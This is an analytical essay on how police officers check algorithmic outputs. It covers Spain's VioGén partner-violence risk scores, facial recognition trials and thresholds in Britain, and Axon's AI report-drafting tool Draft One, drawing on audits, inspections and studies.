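Spanish police rarely change the risk scores they receive, while operators in London's early facial recognition trials rejected more than a third of alerts. These rates don't show how well either group used its judgment, because they don't include what people looked at before deciding. The fullest evidence comes from Spain, where police have scored the risk to victims of partner violence since 2007.

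### From a questionnaire to a patrol

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for cases of violence by men against their current or former female partners. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. They have made over 7.1 million risk assessments of more than 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). Martinez, Garcia and colleagues point out that its designers used classical statistics, not AI, but as with an AI risk score, an officer receives a result and has to decide whether to accept it.

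When a woman reports an attack, an officer interviews her and fills in a form, drawing also on witnesses, documents and police databases. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018), in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, describe the version that police adopted in 2016. It had 39 indicators, such as whether the man had used a weapon, whether he controlled her and whether she depended on him for money. The software adds up the indicators that are present:

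score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₉x₃₉

Each x is 1 if the officer marks the indicator as present and 0 if not. Each w is a weight, larger for indicators that research has linked more closely to repeat violence. The score determines a risk level, which determines what protection the woman gets. The cut-offs in the table come from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms.

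| Level | Score | Examples of compulsory protection | Next assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Up to 9.353 | Information about rights, advice on staying safe | None if the case becomes inactive |
| Low | Up to 21.886 | A 24-hour police number, occasional phone calls | Within 60 days |
| Medium | Up to 34.715 | Occasional patrols near her home and workplace | Within 30 days |
| High | Up to 45.284 | Frequent patrols, some checks on the man's movements | Within 7 days |
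| Extreme | Above 45.284 | Permanent guard, close monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

The designers chose the cut-offs partly to avoid missing repeat attackers and partly to keep the groups in proportion to the resources available for protection. A "low" level therefore reflects both how much danger a woman is in and how many women the police have the resources to protect. In 2021, 87% of the roughly 69,500 active cases were at the bottom two levels, and fewer than 1% were at the top two.

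VioGén's risk scores are accurate enough to help police decide whom to visit first, but they leave many mistakes for officers to find. Catanzaro (2020), in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, reports a 2017 study by the system's own team, which measured its accuracy at between 0.658 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one man attacked again and another did not, the first man's case had the higher score between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the time. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, for the risk of homicide, which can automatically raise a case's risk level, after which the number of high-risk cases almost doubled.

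### Where the 95% comes from

The best-known finding about VioGén is that officers accept the risk level it assigns about 95% of the time. The New York Times attributed this figure to officials in a 2024 investigation that The Star republished. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), also in The Star, presented it as the newspaper's own finding.

The figure is much older. Both Eticas and González Álvarez and colleagues take it from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona, who later contributed to the ministry's book on VioGén. Catanzaro also traces it to a 2014 study. The figure therefore describes what officers did with a form that the ministry replaced in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

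The rules for overriding the level have changed too. According to the 2018 book, officers who disagreed with the level could assign whichever one they thought right. By 2022, according to Eticas, they could only raise it. The 2014 figure can't show that officers still accept the level 95% of the time, though they may well do so, and the officials who spoke to the newspaper evidently believed they did.

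The system makes it easier to agree than to disagree. At the end of an assessment, it summarises the answers and prompts the officer to agree or disagree with the risk level. In the procedure that González Álvarez and colleagues describe, only an officer who disagrees has to choose another level and give reasons. Raising the level also commits the police to more work. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day, and a police union said that some officers are responsible for more than 100 women.

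### Fifty overrides and a hundred errors

Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers are delegating their decision to the system. They may be, but careful officers would often agree with a reasonably good score as well. Some agreement is also inevitable when most cases belong in the same group. Suppose two people sorted the 2021 cases at random, each putting 87% of them in the bottom two levels and 13% in the others. They would agree on which group a case belonged to about 77% of the time:

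0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.77

Officers also use judgment before they see the risk level, when they decide whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or his behaviour controlling. An officer who fears for a woman could mark the doubtful indicators as present and then agree with the higher level that results. The count would include this case as an agreement, even though the officer's own answers had raised the level.

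There is a hint that something like this happens. González Álvarez and colleagues report that the risk levels in follow-up assessments differed somewhat from those in the tests used to design the form. They were not surprised, and explained that the specialists who make these assessments use the system according to their own judgment and experience.

The agreement rate limits how many errors officers can correct by overriding the level. Suppose police make 1,000 assessments and 100 of the levels are wrong, meaning that a thorough investigation would have led to a different level. With 95% agreement, officers override 50 levels. The table assumes that whenever they override a wrong level, they choose the right one.

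| How officers choose the 50 cases | Errors corrected | Correct levels made wrong | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every override corrects an error | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Half of the overrides correct an error | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| At random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

Even in the best case, half of the errors remain. If officers choose which levels to change at random, they add more errors than they fix, because 90% of the levels they change were already right. Overriding reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the changes are correct.

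Leaving a risk level too low can lead to a death, which is far more serious than the police time wasted by raising one unnecessarily. A police force might reasonably accept several unnecessary increases to protect one woman whose risk the software had underestimated.

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told the New York Times that people should give their own decision before they see the machine's. If officers recorded a risk level before seeing VioGén's, the ministry could see how often they then changed it and whether they were right to change it. That would measure deference much better than the agreement rate does.

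### Fifty-five of ninety-eight

The New York Times investigation in The Star reports that since 2007 men had killed at least 247 current or former partners after police assessed the women with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose these women's risk levels, so the newspaper used reports from a Spanish judicial agency, which gave the levels of 98 women who were later killed. Of those, 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

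Some later accounts combine the two totals and put the figure at 55 of 247, or only 22%. This wrongly assumes that all the other women had a higher level.

The correct figure is alarming, but the scores may still be useful. When the newspaper investigated, 83% of active cases were at the bottom two levels. If the levels had nothing to do with danger, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have come from those levels, but only 55 did. The other 43 came from the remaining 17% of cases, which suggests that women at the higher levels were nearly four times as likely to be killed. This comparison is rough because it sets killings over many years against the cases active in 2024, and because women at the higher levels also had more protection.

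So the risk level is some indication of danger, but more than half of these killings were still of women at the levels that receive the least police protection, because most of the women are rated at those levels. Less extreme violence is also fairly common among women at those levels. According to the ministry, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk have reported further harm.

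The ministry's main defence is that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed. The ministry also objects to judging VioGén by the risk levels it gave to women who were later killed, because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner.

No officer could reliably pick out the three women in every 10,000 whose partners will kill them, so a death does not by itself prove that anyone misjudged the case.

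The ministry's claim that VioGén has reduced violence is harder to assess. Repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, according to government figures. But Spain also changed how its police and courts handle these cases in that time. Eticas notes that legal and ethical objections rule out a comparison group of women assessed without the system. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén and works for the ministry, said there would be more killings without it.

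One of the women killed was Lobna Hemid, who told police near Madrid in January 2022 that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, the software returned a low risk level, and the police accepted it. Her husband spent the night in custody and was free the next day. He stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams, and administrators at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both told the newspaper that police had not interviewed them. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. An officer who knew only what was on the form had little reason to override the risk level, however carefully they considered it. Police had a chance to catch the mistake earlier, when they could still have interviewed the neighbours.

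Better information can change the risk level. A woman from southern Spain, whom the newspaper calls Luz, repeatedly received a low level because she was afraid to tell the police everything and knew some of the officers personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

### An override near Seville

In at least one fatal case, officers did override the software and made its mistake worse. *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* (Del Pozo Pérez, 2023) describes a National High Court ruling of September 2020 on the case. VioGén had rated a woman as low risk. Officers of the Civil Guard, a national police force, lowered this to negligible without making further enquiries. A judge then refused her a protection order, citing that level among the reasons, and her husband killed her a month later.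 The court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her properly.

The officers had also left out of the form that the husband had a record of violence against women, that the wife had injuries and he had none, that their children had been present, and that she said he had sexually abused her. Del Pozo Pérez argues that the risk level would have been much higher with these facts. The officers' omissions therefore contributed to the low score even before they changed it.

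This appears to be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whom her husband killed near Seville in 2016. The New York Times presents the negligible risk level as VioGén's own result. If Del Pozo Pérez's account of the ruling is right, officers replaced VioGén's result with a worse one of their own, so the case is a poor example of officers trusting a machine too much.

The judge also used the risk level for something other than its main purpose, which is to help police allocate protection. A judge in Castellón did the same in 2018, after a psychologist reported threats from her husband and VioGén put her at low risk. According to Catanzaro, the judge refused to stop the husband from seeing the couple's two daughters, partly because of that level. Seven months later, the husband killed both girls. The form had estimated the danger to their mother, and VioGén began identifying cases in which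 children may be at risk only in 2019.

Hemid's brother-in-law says that when he asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police would do nothing because she had a low score. Del Pozo Pérez argues that judges should treat the police assessment as one indication among several. Otherwise, an officer who accepts a doubtful risk level also influences people who have never seen the form and may assume the police investigated more thoroughly than they did.

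### The reform of 2025

Spanish officials announced a new protocol after the newspaper's investigation, but said they had planned the update for a long time. The protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished the negligible level. The Ministerio del Interior explains that the old label was misleading, since some of the women who received it later suffered serious attacks. Police must now reassess women at the low level within 60 days if a court order or sentence is in force, and within 90 days if not.

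The protocol gives the officer the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system, but the officer can only raise the risk level, and only on the basis of signs that the form does not cover. This prevents a repeat of the downgrade near Seville. The restriction is sensible, because a level that is too low can do much more harm than one that is too high. But an officer who thinks a level is too high cannot lower it, even if it ties up a patrol that another woman needs more.

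Other changes concern what officers know before they decide. Officers must try to check the woman's account against several sources and give as few "don't know" answers as possible, and they have up to 72 hours to complete the definitive first assessment. They must also tell the woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it, which gives her a chance to point out what is missing.

All the protective measures for a risk level remain compulsory even when a unit lacks the staff to carry them out. In that case, its officers must tell someone with the authority to provide more staff and record the problem in VioGén. An officer who raises a level therefore has an official way to report a shortage, but reporting it does not guarantee extra staff.

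### Forty-two alerts in London

Officers can check a facial recognition alert on the spot. In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes draw on observations of the first long-term police trials of live facial recognition, in London and South Wales. They prefer to call the technology "assisted" rather than "automated" facial recognition because an operator reviewed each alert before officers tried to stop anyone.

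They also argue that alerts change how suspicion begins. An officer on patrol usually notices something and becomes suspicious, but with an alert, the suggestion comes first and the officer then interprets it. They connect this to what the sociologist David Matza called bureaucratic suspicion, which falls on people because of what the police already know about them rather than evidence from a particular crime. A watchlist is a list of such people, so the operator looks at a passer-by who has already been linked to a police record.

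In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray analysed what happened to 42 alerts from six deployments.

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Operators rejected the match | 16 |
| Operators accepted it, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
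| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

Operators rejected 16 alerts (38%), so they were not approving everything. But even if all 16 rejections were right, operators caught at most about half of the wrong alerts, of which there were at least 30. Nearly two-thirds of the people officers stopped had been misidentified, and the identity check in the street cleared them only after police had stopped them.

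These operators rejected outputs more than seven times as often as the Spanish officers did in the 2014 figure, but their review was still unreliable. A high rejection rate may just mean that the software produces many bad matches.

Fussey and colleagues also suggest that the number of alerts officers receive affects how willing they are to intervene, and that this number depends on how the police have set up the system. At the Champions League final in Cardiff, nearly all the alerts were wrong, so officers there had good reason to doubt each new alert.

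Live facial recognition is now far more accurate than in the trials, and almost every alert in London in 2024–25 was correct. If operators had rejected 38% of those correct alerts, they would have dismissed nearly 800. That much scepticism made sense during the trials, but its main effect now would be to let wanted people go. The trials don't show how carefully officers check alerts today.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of facial recognition lacked a sufficient legal basis, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Officers make those choices before any alert, so comparing the two faces correctly afterwards would not limit that discretion.

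### Deference and disregard

The London operators may have acted differently from the Spanish officers because their tasks differed, not because they were more independent-minded. The operators could compare two photographs, and officers usually learned within minutes whether the match was right. A Spanish officer may not learn for months whether the man attacked again. Rejecting an alert also spares the police a stop, whereas raising a risk level gives them more work.

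Police in Spain were sceptical of VioGén at first, officials told the New York Times, but it soon became part of their daily work. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, said investigations used to depend on the individual officer's experience, but VioGén now organises and guides them. He sees this as an improvement, particularly when a young, inexperienced officer takes a report late at night.

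Officers can defer to a tool or disregard it without investigating anything. They defer when they accept its output regardless of the other evidence, and they disregard it when they keep their existing opinion regardless of the output. The officers near Seville disagreed with VioGén and apparently made no enquiries to support their view, so their override involved no more judgment than clicking "agree" would have.

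We can detect deference by asking whether the officer would have acted differently had the output been wrong, as with the two burglary investigators. To detect disregard, we can ask whether any output could have changed the officer's mind. Suppose one officer raises a woman's risk level because a neighbour has described threats that the form doesn't cover, while another interviews the neighbour, learns nothing new and leaves the level alone. Both officers pass both tests, but VioGén would record the first decision as a disagreement and the second as an agreement.

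Officers also have to consider who will take the blame. Agudo observed that people credit such a system when it works, but when it fails they blame a human for not supervising it properly. An officer who accepts a low risk level can point to the software if the woman is attacked, but one who changes the level can defend that decision only with their own reasons.

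## How does operational pressure weaken the human check?

A proper check takes time and often leaves the police without a suspect. A busy force therefore has reasons to check less carefully, or to prefer software settings that produce more wrong matches for its staff to catch. In 2024 British police leaders chose such a setting, knowing that its errors affected some groups more than others. An inspection published two years later examined how their staff were using the software.

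### Investigators who took a match for evidence

In November 2025, the Home Secretary ordered the inspection of retrospective facial recognition. In *Police*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Jones (2026) said the inspectors would look at whether there had been wrongful arrests. The inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces, including the Metropolitan Police, in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

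The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood that a match is intelligence and not evidence, but some of their less experienced colleagues did not. Investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it.

Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to request a search. The people who use the tool most readily are therefore often those who understand it least. New investigators may need it more because they know fewer local offenders by sight, but for the same reason they are less likely to notice that a match makes no sense.

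The inspectors found only a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately as a result. Visits to eight organisations can't show how common such cases are. With about 300,000 searches a year, one mistake per thousand searches would mean 300 mistakes a year.

The inspectors also could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to police chiefs' documents that Wilding and Boffey describe in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of evidence of harm appeared to be "more by luck than design" (quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks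 fail minorities*).

The absence of reports is weak evidence either way. A force can report a wrongful arrest of this kind only if it discovers that it arrested the wrong person and traces the mistake to a face search. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that wants much tighter limits on the technology, says the inspection found that forces were not recording how they used it. If officers leave the search out of the file, nobody who reviews the arrest later will know that software suggested the suspect.

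HMICFRS still considers the searches valuable when police use them properly. One benefit is that forces have less need to publish pictures of unidentified people in public appeals.

### What 779 users knew

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users alongside the inspection. The 779 respondents were about 13% of those eligible, which implies a total of roughly 6,000 eligible users.

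Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third were wrong or unsure about this.

These results are more worrying than the inspectors' findings about junior investigators, because the database's users include the trained operators who make the first comparison. According to the Home Office's *Summary*, the College of Policing trains every user. The respondents had therefore presumably been trained, and the survey suggests that many had forgotten part of their training or never properly learned it.

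The published figure combines users who were unsure with users who were wrong, so it doesn't show how many would have treated a match as evidence. The distinction matters because someone who is unsure can ask a colleague, but someone who is wrong has no reason to. The low response rate could also have skewed the results in either direction. Confident users may have been more willing to answer, which would mean the true figures are worse, but the survey could equally have attracted people with complaints about their training.

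### One file in a hundred

An audit could show whether staff are doing the checks. National rules require every force to examine 1% of its retrospective searches. LBC reports the National Police Chiefs' Council's results for England and Wales.

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
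| Had an auditor who could not access the national database | 2 |
| Made no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Twelve of the 43 forces examined at least as many files as they had to, so it would be misleading to say that only two complied. The other 31 either lacked a working auditor or, in 22 cases, did not show that they had done the work, although some of those 22 may have done it and failed to send in the paperwork.

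Even full compliance would reveal little in a small force. If it makes fewer than 1,000 requests a year, 1% is ten files at most. Suppose investigators failed to corroborate one match in every 20. The chance that ten randomly chosen files would include none of these failures is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the audit would miss the problem in three years out of five. A force with 25,000 requests would examine 250 files and almost certainly find it. Small forces need to examine a larger share of their searches to learn as much, but a flat 1% rule asks the same share of everyone.

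### The setting that cost too many leads

Wilding and Boffey report that police leaders learned in September 2024 about the software's uneven errors. The National Police Chiefs' Council then briefly imposed a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

The council's documents show that the change also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the change after forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

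But these percentages count lists of candidates rather than offenders, so they can't show how many correct matches the forces lost. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software with good photographs, the software found 92% of the people in the database even at a threshold of 0.90. If police images were that good, the higher threshold would have removed few correct matches, and most of the lists that disappeared would have contained only innocent people. But police images are often poor, which can lower the score of a correct match, so the higher threshold probably also removed many correct matches. The council could have settled the question by sampling earlier matches that scored below the new threshold and checking how many had led to the right person.

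The lower threshold also made the human check harder. In the laboratory's tests, lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 made searches for people who were not in the database more than ten times as likely to return a wrong face. An operator who missed half of the wrong faces at 0.85 would have to miss fewer than one in 25 at 0.80 to let through the same number, and lowering the threshold does not make operators better at comparing faces.

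The extra work is spread unevenly across the people in the database. The next table shows, by the group of the person in the probe image, how often a search returned a wrong face when that person wasn't in the database.

| Threshold | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
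| 0.80 | none | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | none | none | 0.4% | none | none | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | none | none | none | none | none | none |

Age mattered as well. At 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

Setting the threshold at 0.90 removed the wrong faces, but the share of people found still differed by race. The software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A missed match, however, does not put an innocent person under suspicion, which is the main danger of a wrong match.

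The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* suggests that it was about 0.80 or below. The *Summary* says that, at the setting police use, the software finds more than 99% of the people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software does so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

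The laboratory also estimated who would appear at the top of the list if police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. It used a threshold of 0.70 and assumed the person in the probe image was never in the database, so every candidate was wrong. The shares of arrests below come from the arrest counts in its report for the six groups it studied.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
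|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |

The real imbalance is probably smaller, because the test collection held equal numbers of photographs from each group, while the national database contains far more white men and therefore more white lookalikes. Even so, the estimate suggests that a careless check would harm some groups much more than others.

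The police argued that trained people would catch the errors. The laboratory evaluated only the algorithm, so it did not test this claim. When the council lowered the threshold, it knew roughly how many leads it would regain, but not how many of the additional wrong matches its staff would catch.

Pete Fussey, who helped evaluate the London trials, asked whether facial recognition becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He argued that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights. The forces' complaint was about more than convenience, because a lost lead may mean that a violent man stays free. But they could count lost leads within days, whereas an innocent person whom the police question and release may never find out that software was involved. Leaders who can see only one of these harms will tend to reduce that one.

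### Who knew about the bias

Few people outside the police and the Home Office had a chance to object. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers learned of the laboratory's findings in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The public saw the report in December 2025.

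The data protection regulator learned of the bias only about a week before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, since the regulator had regularly talked to the Home Office and the police about their use of data.

The delay also affected the human check. An operator who knows that the software returns far more wrong faces for young Black women can examine those candidates more closely or demand better evidence. But until December 2025, an operator could not have learned this from anything the Home Office had published about the laboratory's tests.

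### A search before every case closes

Police forces were under pressure to search more images. HMICFRS's *An inspection into how effectively the police investigate crime* (2025) describes a long decline in successful prosecutions, which leaves too many victims without justice. Price (2025), Cheshire's police and crime commissioner, quotes one of the remedies it recommended, which was that by the end of June 2025 chief constables should tell investigators to search any available image against the national database before the force closes a case.

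In March 2025, the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition technology and praised those that searched most, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police were already using it for minor offences such as mail theft as well as violent crime. Ministers had known about the bias for about five months when the inspectorate made its recommendation.

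The recommendation is reasonable, since a burglary victim could fairly ask why the police closed the case without running a search that takes seconds. But it also changes which cases produce matches. Investigators who search just before closing a case have usually tried their other lines of enquiry without finding a suspect, so these are the cases where corroboration is hardest to find.

A search at this stage also gives the investigator a strong interest in the result, because rejecting every candidate closes the case with no suspect, while accepting one keeps it open. But an investigator with 30 open thefts may prefer to reject a good match, since following it up means finding witnesses and phone records, and closing the case takes a few minutes. In both situations, the investigator would be deciding based on workload rather than resemblance.

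The amount of checking depends on the number of searches and the threshold. At 300,000 searches a year, a threshold that returns a potential match in 56% of searches produces 168,000 candidate lists, while one that does so in 14% produces 42,000. Police leaders asked for more searches and a looser threshold, and each meant more lists to check.

There is no direct evidence that the extra searches have made individual checks shorter or worse, and the inspectors blamed poor understanding mainly on training and guidance. But forces tend to measure what is easy to count. Jacques reports in *Forces must improve the effectiveness of crime investigations, says HMICFRS* (2025) that the same 2025 inspection found forces recording how often they updated victims instead of how useful the updates were. A force could easily do the same with face searches by counting them instead of assessing the quality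 of the checks.

### Blurred photographs

Inspectors found that the images police submit are part of the problem. These images included blurred photographs and frames showing several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

A poor image makes the operator's job harder, and it also means that a strict threshold loses more genuine leads. The National Physical Laboratory says that image quality can change the scores of both right and wrong matches, so police may need to adjust the threshold. If forces collected better images, they might be able to raise it without losing so many genuine leads. For example, an officer could ask a shop for the original video file. In 2017, many officers in South Wales photographed the screen instead. Asking for the file takes longer on the day, but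 it could save the operator from judging a doubtful match later.

### Greater Manchester, Essex and London

In a first round of five audits, the ICO reviewed policies, interviewed people and inspected records, and found that forces differed considerably. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented legal basis but still needed to make significant improvements.

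Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches. It had no policy on using the national database for these searches and had not defined who was responsible for what, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. When roles are unclear, each person can assume somebody else has done the checking. For example, the operator may leave corroboration to an investigator who thinks the operator has already confirmed the match.

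The ICO rated the Metropolitan Police "reasonable" overall, but made 18 recommendations about its retrospective facial recognition searches and marked three urgent. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the force's data protection officer appeared detached from overseeing the searches. For live facial recognition, the force did not refresh staff training or officially record who had completed it, so it could not easily prove that an officer responding to an alert knew how to judge it.

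Staff in London also told the ICO that they search the national database only when the force's own system returns no match. The second search is reasonable because the offender may have a record elsewhere, but the national database is much larger, so an innocent lookalike is more likely to turn up. An investigator should know that a match came from a second search, and the ICO found that the force had not properly documented this process.

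Essex Police, by contrast, earned the highest rating for its retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

These ratings cover data protection, such as whether a force has a policy, keeps logs and deletes images on time. They don't measure how often its staff accept a wrong match. A force with excellent paperwork could still have operators who are bad at matching faces, although a force without a policy is unlikely to know how good its operators are.

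### The case for better management

Supporters of the technology can answer that these problems come from bad management, which the police can fix without giving up the tool. Much of the evidence supports this. Experienced investigators mostly understood how much weight to give a match, so officers can learn to do so. Essex and Greater Manchester operated under the same national law, yet one was rated far above the other. Ten forces audited more files than they had to. Inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police for the software it uses to manage and analyse its searches. Forces accepted 93 of the five audits' 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part.

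Poor management was also partly to blame for the biased software. The laboratory tested an algorithm from 2020, and its maker, Cognitec, had since released better ones, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An earlier upgrade might have reduced the trade-off police leaders faced between investigative leads and fairness.

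Poor enquiries also occur in cases that don't involve AI. An investigator who fails to corroborate a face match might also fail to corroborate a neighbour's tip. By September 2026 the inspectorate had assessed 13 forces under its new inspection programme and rated none of them good at investigating crime. Four were adequate, seven required improvement and two were inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026).

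This last point weakens the supporters' case as much as it helps. The police say that an ordinary investigation will expose a wrong match, so the match is not dangerous. If most of the forces inspected do not investigate ordinary crime well enough, that protection is weakest in the places that need it. The software can also supply far more suspects than neighbours do.

Inspectors found these gaps at least three months after the police had reissued their guidance on manual checks, which is a disappointing early result for training. The reminder may have reached the wrong people, since it was aimed at the database's users, and Biometric Update says that most of the existing guidance is for operators. The inspectorate now wants the College of Policing to cover manual checks in investigators' national training, which would address this particular gap.

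Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead on the national database, says work on training, oversight and performance monitoring is already under way. The inspectorate wants every force to have a policy by mid-2027 and mandatory training in place by the end of that year. At the current rate, police will run more than 300,000 further searches before then.

Better training would probably have helped the investigators who mistook a match for evidence, but it would not have changed the decision about the threshold. The leaders who made that decision had read the laboratory's findings and understood what the lower setting would do. They were dealing with police forces that were losing leads, and they had no comparable figure for how many people those leads would wrongly implicate.

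The inspectorate has asked the police chiefs to decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must collect about their searches. If forces record only searches and matches, a stricter match threshold will always look worse because it produces fewer matches. Requiring them to record also how many suspects they later cleared, and how each match was corroborated, would let people debating a threshold weigh the lost matches against the harm of wrongly suspecting someone.

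## What changes when AI drafts the police report or the intelligence?

When AI writes the first draft of a police report, the officer approves an account of the event instead of writing one. A report is supposed to record what the officer saw and why they acted, and courts test the officer's testimony against it. AI can also introduce false information into decisions made away from the street, as it did in Birmingham in 2025.

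The legal scholar Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a report is often the only official record of an incident. Judges use it to help decide whether there was probable cause, whether the suspect stays in jail before trial and whether to exclude evidence, and the two sides use it in plea bargaining. Many readers of a report will therefore never hear the officer questioned about it.

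British and American courts both ask what officers knew when they acted. If an AI draft contains a good reason that the officer didn't have at the time, and the officer signs it, the court will judge the officer's decision on a reason that played no part in it.

### From the body camera to the signature

Draft One is a report-writing tool from Axon, the world's largest maker of body-worn cameras. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man’s Hand*, and EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, describe how it works:

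1. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. It does not use the video.
2. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest.
3. A version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative with standard sections, including one on the basis for suspicion or probable cause.
4. The officer edits the draft, which has bracketed gaps for missing information. Axon says the draft can also contain deliberate errors for the officer to correct, and that a police force can require officers to write a certain amount themselves.
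5. The officer signs a statement that they have reviewed the text and made it consistent with their recollection, then copies it into the report.
6. When the officer closes the window, the draft disappears.

Associated Press (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with a police dog. The sergeant would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, but let AI software produce the first draft.

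A draft based on a recording has an advantage over one based on memory. An officer who writes up a fight at the end of a shift may forget who threatened whom, while the recording has the words. But if an officer searches a car because it smells of cannabis and never mentions the smell aloud, the recording won't contain the reason for the search, and the officer has to notice that it is missing from the draft.

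Because the drafting software does not use the video, police in Manchester, New Hampshire, were trained to describe their actions and observations aloud while the camera was running. This could give a court a better record of what an officer was thinking at the time, but it also gives the officer's words more influence over the draft. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the software could write that the man resisted.

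### Forty-two officers with Draft One

Axon advertised Draft One with a testimonial from a Colorado police department that it had cut report-writing time by 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*

Adams and colleagues tested the claim in Manchester in 2024. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. For 755 reports, they measured the time from opening the form to submitting it. The ranges below follow from their published standard errors.

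| Reports | Average without AI | Estimated difference with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes shorter | 107 minutes shorter to 48 minutes longer |
| All except the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes longer | 4 minutes shorter to 10 minutes longer |
| Those that took under an hour | 30 minutes | Less than a minute longer | 3 minutes shorter to 4 minutes longer |

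None of these differences is statistically significant. The first row is not very informative, because a few reports that stayed open for a very long time dominate the average. When the researchers analysed all the reports using a method that gives less weight to extreme values, the AI group was about 2% faster, with an interval from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. This result is consistent with a modest time saving, but not with one of 82%.

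The study measured the time spent on the whole report, including the separate entries officers must make for every witness and piece of property. Draft One may therefore have reduced the time spent writing without much effect on the total. The trial also covered only one police department.

Editing also took time. According to Techdirt, Manchester officers had to remove irrelevant material, fix inaccuracies and add important facts that the software had left out. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial partly because reviewing the drafts used up the time saved.

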